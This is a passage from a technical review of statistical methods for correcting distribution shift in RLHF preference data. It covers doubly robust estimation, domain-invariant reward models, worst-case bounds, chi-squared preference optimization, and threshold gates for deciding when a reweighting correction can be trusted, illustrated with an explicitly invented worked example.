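One test used conversations from a collection called PRISM. The source was 1,000-item samples of conversations on controversial topics, and the target was unguided conversations. GPT-5 gave the ratings in place of the human raters, on a scale of 1 to 100. The other test used human ratings of harm, from 1 to 4, for 300 conversations in DICES. The target conversations contained several kinds of harm, while the source contained only one. The table averages over several strengths of shift and uses 95% intervals.

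| Method | PRISM error | PRISM interval coverage | DICES error | DICES interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Predictions alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Doubly robust, separate weight models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, direct weights | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

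PPI++ failed because its human labels came from the source distribution. Weighting alone may have had such a huge error on PRISM because the weights had the wrong average and the estimate was not self-normalized. If the true mean rating were 80, weights that averaged 0.7 instead of 1 would lower the estimate by 24 points. The doubly robust method is less sensitive to this problem because it multiplies the weights by small residuals instead of whole ratings.

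These results show that the method can handle imperfect overlap, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle missing coverage. Guerdan and colleagues created milder shifts by mixing target conversations into the source, and their intervals were reliable only up to moderate shifts. They also assume that people with the same recorded characteristics rate the same content alike in the source and target.

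### Doubly robust preference optimization

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use the same idea to train a policy. Their estimate of how often the policy beats the reference model starts with a preference model's predictions for fresh responses from the policy, each compared with the logged responses. It then adds a correction for every labeled pair:

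½ × [w(y1) − w(y2)] × (Z − g),

where Z is 1 if people preferred y1, g is the predicted probability of that, and w is the policy's density ratio for one response. If w(y1) = 3, w(y2) = 1 and g = 0.6, a human vote for y1 adds 0.4. The ratios do not multiply as they do for a whole pair, because the opponent always comes from the reference model.

Xu and colleagues tested their method on movie reviews by estimating a policy's win rate against the reference, where the true rate was 68.1%. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference model with an untuned one, or both. The error in the estimate stayed large only when both were wrong, as the theory predicts. In training for summarization, their method won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. On dialogue, one version beat PPO 57% of the time and was about equal to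 DPO. These results compare whole training methods, so they don't show how much the weighted correction contributed.

The theory still requires an upper limit on the density ratios, and in practice Xu and colleagues clip them. Clipping leaves some of the preference model's errors uncorrected. For responses missing from the source data, the method relies on the preference model alone.

### Reward models with shared features

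Another approach assumes that people like the same underlying qualities in the source and the target. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose DIAL, which trains one network on labeled source pairs and unlabeled target responses. One output predicts the reward. The other, called the critic, learns to tell source from target by the network's internal representations. Training alternates between three updates:

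1. Improve the critic, so that it estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations. This distance is the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, and it is finite even if they do not overlap.
2. Change the representations to reduce that distance.
3. Change the representations and the reward output to predict the source preferences better.

Their error bound is

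target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance,

where K limits how fast the reward can change between nearby responses. For the bound to be useful after training, responses with similar representations must also be ones that people rank alike. The training cannot guarantee this because it has no target labels.

The table compares DIAL, built on a two-billion-parameter model, with reward models trained only on source labels and with reward models trained on target labels. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows rank correlation with human scores.

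| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Model-rewritten to original Reddit posts | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labeled examples to the full data set | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Parts of essays to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL almost closed the gap in translation, where each pair keeps its content and therefore the same preferred response. The second row shows a shift from synthetic to human text, which is also an easy case because the model made the synthetic text just by rewriting existing posts in a formal style. On essays, where the source and target differ in length and complexity, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap, and a simpler method that continued training on source text did slightly better (0.562 against 0.556).

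Wu and Choudhury describe how DIAL can fail on a task of picking the odd one out. In their example, the source always hides a vegetable among fruits, while the target hides a fruit among vegetables. A network can align the source and target representations and still learn "not fruit", which is right for every source example and wrong for every target example. More varied target data may help, and DIAL avoided similar shortcuts in their odd-one-out tests. They leave transfer to language-model-generated text for future work. DIAL also makes the usual overlap checks uninformative, because training makes the source and target representations look alike whether or not their preferences match.

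### Worst-case bounds

A developer who wants to assume nothing about the uncovered responses can report the full range of possible win rates. If 30% of the target is uncovered and the win rate on the rest is 60%, the covered part contributes 0.7 × 60 = 42 percentage points. The uncovered part contributes between 0 and 30, so the overall win rate lies between 42% and 72%. More source data would make the 60% estimate more precise, but the bounds would remain 30 points apart.

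Such wide bounds can still help with a decision. The overall win rate falls below 50% only if the uncovered win rate is below (50 − 42)/30, or about 27%. Without new labels, the developer would have to argue that a rate that low is implausible. If 50 new labels give an uncovered win rate of 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 64%, the bounds narrow to 53% and 61% before allowing for error in the covered estimate.

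The bounds require an outcome with known limits, such as a win rate or accuracy, so they don't work for a reward model's training loss. They also depend on the share of the target distribution that the data doesn't cover. The developer can estimate this share from unlabeled target responses, but only with a sound definition of what counts as covered.

### Keeping the policy near its data

If the developer is still training the policy, a penalty can change the target itself by discouraging responses that are rare in the data. DPO has an implicit KL penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as the reference model does. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 500 million times. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), reduces the limit to about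 1 + R/β, which is 21 for the same values. It replaces log ρ in the DPO loss with ρ + log ρ, where ρ = π_θ/π_ref, and clips the resulting difference between the two responses.

The chi-squared divergence is a natural penalty because it limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. If ε is the root mean square error on reference responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

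E_π|error| = E_ref[ρ × |error|] ≤ ε × √(1 + χ²).

A larger χ² also means a smaller ESS, so the penalty discourages changes to the policy that would make the old data less useful for judging it.

The example with two rare responses shows the drawback. Suppose there are 100 comparisons, and the reference model writes a safe response half the time and each rare response 0.5% of the time. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and all other responses have a reward of 0. About 13% of data sets contain neither rare response, so the reward model can only guess which of the two is good. With β = 0.1, the formulas of Huang and colleagues give the following results.

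| | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rare response that the reward model favors | 60% | 3% |
| True average reward if the guess is wrong | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| True average reward if the guess is right | 0.80 | 0.50 |

χPO prevents the large loss but also gives up most of the possible gain. If both guesses were equally likely, the average rewards would be nearly the same. Caution is more valuable in practice because training seeks out high predicted rewards, and many of those are overestimates.

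On summaries of Reddit posts, χPO and DPO had similar win rates under standard settings (56.5% and 55.8%). With four passes through the data instead of one, χPO's win rate was 48.0% and DPO's was 38.0%. With one pass and a penalty ten times weaker, χPO's was 50.6% and DPO's was 14.7%. χPO mainly helped when settings were badly chosen, and it did not clearly improve on well-tuned DPO.

χPO is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy the data cover well. This guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that for more general preferences, no method can rely on coverage of the best policy alone. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the approach to settings that require privacy or robustness to corrupted labels. If people wrote the labeled responses, the reference model must also imitate their writing closely, or the penalty will keep the policy near the reference model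 but not near the labeled data. If the reference model does imitate them closely, the policy would have to keep writing much like those people, even where a different style would be better.

### Comparing the options

| Option | New target labels | Main assumption | Can the developer test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label uncovered responses | Roughly 50 to 200 | Random sampling, with annotators whose preferences matter | Yes, through the sampling plan and choice of annotators |
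| Prediction-powered inference | Somewhat fewer | Human-labeled and judged responses share a distribution | Yes, by drawing both from one pool |
| Doubly robust estimation | None | Predictions hold where coverage is missing | Only with target labels |
| Domain-invariant reward model | None | The same features win in source and target | Only with target labels |
| Worst-case bounds | None | The outcome has limits and the uncovered share is right | Mostly, with unlabeled responses |
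| Chi-squared penalty | None | The reference model matches the labeled data | Partly, by comparing the two kinds of text |

Testing a prediction about uncovered responses takes fewer labels than training a new reward model. Labeling about 50 randomly chosen uncovered responses gives an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point error in their predicted win rate, and labeling about 200 gives the same chance of detecting a 10-point error. If 30% of the target is uncovered, those errors would change the estimated overall win rate by 6 and 3 points.

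## Which checks should decide whether a correction is used?

Labeling new pairs from the target distribution is the most direct way to test a correction, but other checks can catch many bad corrections before anyone labels a pair. A check becomes a gate once the developer sets a threshold and decides in advance what to do if the data don't meet it.

### The order of the checks

1. Name the target, the quantity to estimate and the largest acceptable error (the tolerance). Then check that source and target annotators have the same preferences.
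2. Measure coverage on unlabeled target samples.
3. Test the estimated density ratio.
4. Inspect k-hat, the ESS and the largest weight's share, using raw weights, both overall and for each type of prompt.
5. Vary the clipping limit and see how far the estimate moves.
6. Compare the estimate with new target labels.

The first two steps check for problems that no weight on the text can fix. The ratio comes before the weights because a good ESS is of little use if the weights correct toward the wrong distribution. Clipping comes after the raw weights because it improves k-hat and the ESS whether or not it improves the estimate. Labels come last because they cost the most, and their results can override those of every earlier check.

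Vehtari and Bockting's workflow for cross-validation starts with the method that takes the least computation and moves on only when that method's checks fail. That order would be risky here because the ESS takes almost no computation but can be high even when the data miss half the target distribution.

For the first step, new annotators can judge a sample of the old pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes further checks, such as whether annotators answer consistently and whether framing the question differently changes their answers. It suggests excluding unreliable annotations or giving them less weight. Excluding pairs changes the source distribution, so the developer needs to re-estimate the density ratio. If the developer adds reliability weights instead, the ESS should be calculated from each pair's reliability weight multiplied by its importance weight.

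### Five actions

- Use full weights if the data pass every gate.
- Use tempered weights if the data cover the target but the weights have a heavy tail, provided the estimate barely changes with the amount of tempering or clipping. The result is a partial correction. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference*, similarly treat heavily clipped estimates as "regularized approximations", because clipping does not create overlap.
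- Trim the target, and state the new one, if the uncovered part is easy to identify and the reward model will not have to score it.
- Collect new labels if the uncovered or unstable part matters to the decision.
- Refuse the correction if preferences differ or the ratio fails its tests, and no new labels are available. The unweighted result then describes only the source.

Landesberg and Narayan published the closest existing scheme for language-model data. Their default checks require an ESS of at least 30% of the sample, a tail index of at least 2 (a k of at most 0.5), and minimum values for judge-score overlap and TTC. If the data fails any of these checks, they recommend overlap weights, a restricted target or new responses. If the tail index is below 1, they advise against drawing any conclusions from the old data. If more than 5% of target scores fall outside the range of the labeled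 scores and the calibration curve is flat at its ends, they report only rankings and bounds, not absolute scores.

### Where the thresholds come from

| Gate | Threshold | Origin | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preferences | Difference between annotator groups within the tolerance | The decision at hand | No known use as a gate for weighting |
| Coverage | Uncovered share within the tolerance | Worst-case bound for outcomes between 0 and 1 | A similar rule for judge scores, on language-model responses |
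| Density ratio | Standardized differences within 0.1 on features left out of the fit | Medical convention | Medical studies |
| k-hat | At most 0.7, lower for small samples | Theory and simulation | Bayesian models |
| Largest share | At most 1% | Rule of thumb | Only outside language models, with limits up to 10% |
| ESS | Large enough for the tolerance | Variance formula | Fixed percentages, on language-model responses and in reinforcement learning |
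| Clipping | Change in the estimate within the tolerance | The decision at hand | A similar rule on hospital records |
| Label audit | Interval for the error within the tolerance | Power calculation | Significance tests, on language-model responses |

No published study seems to have tested any of these thresholds on weighted preference pairs. Several follow from the tolerance, so a developer can derive those for the decision at hand.

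Under the worst-case bounds, a tolerance of 5 points limits the uncovered share to 5%. Landesberg and Narayan justify their 5% limit on out-of-range scores in the same way.

If a reward model is right about 80% of the time, the right-or-wrong outcome has a standard deviation of 0.4, and a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points requires an ESS of about (1.96 × 0.4/0.05)² = 250. As with the stroke registry, this requirement can't be stated as a fixed percentage of the sample size.

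### How many labels an audit needs

If the predicted accuracy is a fixed number and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, an audit with m labels has a standard error of 0.4/√m. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the usual 5% level, the bias must be 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a bias of 0.05 therefore takes

m = (2.8 × 0.4/0.05)² ≈ 500 labels,

while 200 labels can detect a bias of about 0.08.

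A weighted estimate has its own error, which raises the standard error of the comparison to 0.4 × √(1/m + 1/ESS). For 80% power, the audit needs about 560 labels with an ESS of 4,800, about 1,000 with an ESS of 1,000, and about 3,000 with an ESS of 600. Below an ESS of about 500, no number of labels is enough. The labels would still measure accuracy well, but the audit could not establish whether the weighting works.

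The labeled pairs must be a random sample of the target. In a test on 9,999 preference pairs, Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a judge on pairs in which the first response won 30% of the time, compared with about 51% in the test pairs. The resulting estimate was 0.14 too low.

### An invented case with 20,000 pairs

The numbers in this case are invented. A developer has a reward model and 20,000 labeled pairs of human-written responses that the model was not trained on. The target is pairs of responses written by a new language model for the same prompts. Of these prompts, 40% are factual questions, 40% ask for advice and 20% ask for stories. The developer wants to know the reward model's accuracy on the target to within 5 percentage points.

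New annotators first judge 400 of the old pairs. They choose the recorded winner 74% of the time and agree with one another 75% of the time. The margin of error on this difference is about 6 points, so the result is consistent with the new and original annotators having the same preferences but does not prove that they do.

The developer then samples 10,000 target pairs and counts a pair as covered if at least 20 source pairs match its prompt type, lengths and formatting. To check this definition, the developer splits the source pairs into two halves and finds that 99% of one half is covered by the other.

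A classifier estimates the density ratio from a short list of features. When the developer trains it to distinguish two random halves of the source, the weights are nearly equal and the ESS is 98%, as it should be. On the real data for questions and advice, 39% of target pairs contain a closing summary, which was not among the classifier's features. The weighted share in the source is 36%, a standardized difference of 0.06.

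| | Questions | Advice | Stories | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source pairs | 8,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Target covered | 97% | 96% | 45% | 86% |
| Average raw weight | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| k-hat | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Largest share | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| ESS | 4,800 | 600 | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| Accuracy, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy, raw weights | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
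| Accuracy, clipped at 10 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy, new labels | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The overall k-hat and largest share are just inside their limits. The overall ESS is 14% of the sample, which would pass a 10% gate but fail a 30% gate. These figures don't show that the advice weights have a heavy tail, or that the stories, despite their excellent weights, cover less than half of their target.

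For questions, the developer uses full weights and audits them with 560 human labels. The labels give an accuracy of 0.79 (442 of 560), and the weighted estimate is 0.80. The difference is −0.011 with a margin of 0.035, so the interval lies within the tolerance.

For advice, k-hat is above 0.7, and clipping the weights at 10 moves the estimate by 5 points, the most allowed. Auditing the weighted estimate would take about 3,000 labels. The developer instead measures accuracy directly with 500 labels and gets 0.69, with a margin of error of 4 points.

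For stories, trimming would give an accuracy of 0.79 on the covered 45%. But the reward model will have to score all stories, so the developer should not report an overall accuracy before labeling another 500 randomly chosen pairs. On those pairs, the developer finds an accuracy of 0.65.

The weighted estimate for all pairs is 0.76, with a margin of 0.016. The labels alone give 0.72, with a margin of 0.023. Using the weighted estimate for questions in place of the labeled one changes the overall estimate to 0.73 and narrows the margin to 0.019. Weighting therefore adds only a little precision once the pairs are labeled.

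### Thresholds for training

A weight that is harmless in an average can dominate a training step. In the invented case, the largest weight is 150, or 0.9% of the total. In a batch of 64 pairs, the other 63 have a combined weight of about 54, so this one pair accounts for almost three-quarters of the batch's weight. Training also has two effects that a single weighted average lacks. A small learning rate averages some of this noise over many steps, and the weights may eventually stop affecting a network that fits every label.

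Training can also benefit from weights that would bias an estimate of the loss. A tempered correction may produce a better reward model than a full one, because the model needs to rank target responses well, which doesn't require an unbiased loss estimate. Ackermann and colleagues therefore compared tempering powers by the quality of the final policy.

A pair's influence depends on its gradient as well as its weight. If the reward model gives the recorded winner a probability q, the loss −log q changes with the score difference at a rate of 1 − q. A pair with a weight of 30 and q = 0.99 therefore has an influence of 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. A pair with a weight of 3 and q = 0.2 has an influence of 2.4, eight times as much. The full gradient also depends on how strongly the network's parameters affect the two scores.

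Huang and colleagues note in their work on VCPO that the ESS of the weights approximates the noise in a gradient only if weights and gradients are weakly related. Developers should therefore check the tail of weight times loss if they report an average loss, and the tail of weight times gradient size if they train with the weights. In the invented case, k-hat for weight times loss is 0.42 for questions but 0.93 for advice. There seems to be no published threshold for weight times gradient size in reward models.

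Whether to use a correction for training should be decided by the reward model's accuracy on labeled target pairs. Suppose the developer trains one reward model with equal weights and another with full weights on questions and weights raised to the power 0.5 on advice. On the 500 labeled advice pairs, only the weighted model is right on 40 pairs and only the unweighted model is right on 20. The weighted model is therefore 4 percentage points more accurate, with an interval of about 1 to 7. This supports using tempered weights for training, even though the weighted estimate for advice was too unstable to use. Detecting smaller gains takes more labeled pairs. For example, if exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of pairs, detecting a 3-point gain with 80% power takes about 870 labeled pairs.

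### False passes and false refusals

A false pass is accepting a correction whose error exceeds the tolerance, and a false refusal is rejecting one whose error is within it. Rejecting the advice estimate may have been a false refusal, since the raw weights gave 0.71, only 0.02 above the 0.69 from the labels.

In the experiment with five policies, the identical copy would fail the 30% gate on its raw ESS. The gate would be wrong to reject this policy, but the low ESS does correctly signal a problem with the likelihoods. The policy with the changed system prompt would pass the same gate after stabilization, even though its TTC is well below the limit. Landesberg and Narayan include TTC in their list of gates but omit it from their step-by-step algorithm, so a developer who followed the algorithm with stabilized weights could detect the problem only by checking the overlap of judge scores.

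Vehtari and Bockting found both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances with other methods. When they refitted the model for every omitted group, their rule rejected 100% and 98% of runs on two data sets where the typical error was only 0.74 and 0.68 nats. With a form of mixture sampling, a check on the predicted error alone would have accepted 20% of runs on a data set where the bias was 28 nats. All of those runs failed a convergence check or had a k-hat above 0.7, so a rule that required all the checks would have rejected them.

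Requiring a correction to pass more checks also increases the chance of rejecting a good one. If five independent checks each reject a good correction 5% of the time, at least one of them will reject it about 23% of the time.

Agreement between a doubly robust estimate and the fitted outcome model is a weaker check when the weights are clipped, because clipping shrinks the weighted correction and so pulls the two estimates together even if the outcome model is wrong. Rhee clipped weights at 10 and required the two estimates to agree to within 0.02. The gap was 0.055 with one definition of the reward and 0.007 with another that adjusted for confounding, so only the second passed.

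Audits with significance tests have a similar weakness, because a small or noisy sample makes them easier to pass. Landesberg and Narayan tested four policies and lowered the significance level from 0.05 to 0.0125 to avoid false alarms. With 500 labels and a standard deviation of 0.4, that change cuts the chance of detecting a bias of 0.05 from 80% to about 62%. Requiring the whole interval to lie within the tolerance avoids this weakness, but accurate corrections can then fail when there are too few labels. In the audit of questions, a perfectly accurate correction would pass only 60% of the time with 560 labels, and raising that to 80% would take about 780.

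### Choosing a method after seeing the results

If a developer decides whether to use a correction after seeing its effect, the usual confidence interval no longer applies. Du and colleagues keep the full weighted correction to their outcome model when its standard error shows that it is distinguishable from zero, and otherwise use the model alone. This rule can affect results in small samples but not in very large ones.

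Using a correction only when it is statistically significant biases its average size. Suppose the right correction is 0.04 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The developer keeps the estimate about half the time, and the kept estimates average 0.055, which is too large. If the dropped estimates count as zero, the overall average is 0.029, which is too small.

The rule also does not detect missing overlap. In one test by Du and colleagues, the source had too few cases of a kind that made up most of the target, and the outcome model was misspecified. They kept almost the whole correction, yet the error in the estimated effect of neighbors' treatment was 0.96, compared with 0.30 when the model was correctly specified.

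Choosing whether to use a correction using only the text and weights is safer, because the choice then cannot favor a particular outcome. It is not completely safe, since samples that happen to miss the largest weights are more likely to pass. The clipping test uses the outcomes, so the developer should fix the candidate limits and the decision rule before running it. The developer should also measure final accuracy on labels that were not used to choose the method.

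Removing candidates with poor overlap before comparing them can also help. Schweisthal and colleagues limited their main analysis of best-of-N selection to N of at most 256 and used N = 512 only as a stress test. With the doubly robust estimate, including 512 among the choices raised the harm that remained after applying a rule meant to select safe improvements from 0.12 to 0.24 in one test and from 0.14 to 0.33 in another. With weighting alone, the harm stayed at 0.00 and 0.01, probably because the intervals were so wide that the rule rarely selected a change.

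### Setting thresholds with hidden labels

Developers who have labels from several sources can measure how well their gates work:

1. Treat one labeled source as the target and hide its labels.
2. Run the gates and the correction using the other sources.
3. Reveal the hidden labels and record whether the error was within the tolerance.
4. Repeat with other sources as the target, and choose thresholds that keep false passes acceptably rare.
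5. Test the chosen thresholds on sources that played no part in choosing them.

Du and colleagues ran a similar check on a field experiment on weather insurance in three regions of China. They hid each region's results in turn and used the other regions' results to predict two effects in the hidden region. Five of the six 95% intervals contained the region's own estimate. In the exception, they predicted an effect of 0.056, with an interval of 0.004 to 0.090, but the region's own estimate was −0.007.

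Six comparisons are too few to set a threshold. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted corrections are bad, a developer would need about 59 accepted corrections with no failures. Repeated runs on the same data do not count as separate tests, so when choosing a threshold, the thousands of runs by Vehtari and Bockting are closer to 37 cases, one for each combination of model and data set.

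The targets whose labels are hidden must also resemble the real target. Thresholds that work when correcting from one group of human writers to another may fail when correcting from human to model-written responses, so at least some trials should hide labels on model-written responses.

Some researchers object to fixed cut-offs. Vehtari and Bockting acknowledge that no theoretical bound determines their thresholds, and that an error of 1 nat matters more when two models differ by 2 nats than when they differ by 20. Huang and colleagues avoid a cut-off in VCPO by adjusting the learning rate gradually. Du and colleagues found that the error in one of their effects correlated at about 0.65 with a measure of how much two networks differed, and they suggest that a large difference is a reason to widen the interval or find a closer source.

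Gradual adjustments suit problems that get worse by degrees, such as a heavy tail in the weights, but they do not help with stories that have no counterpart in the source data. For those stories, developers have to decide whether to pay for labels. Fixing a threshold in advance also makes it harder for them to excuse a bad diagnostic after seeing a result they like.
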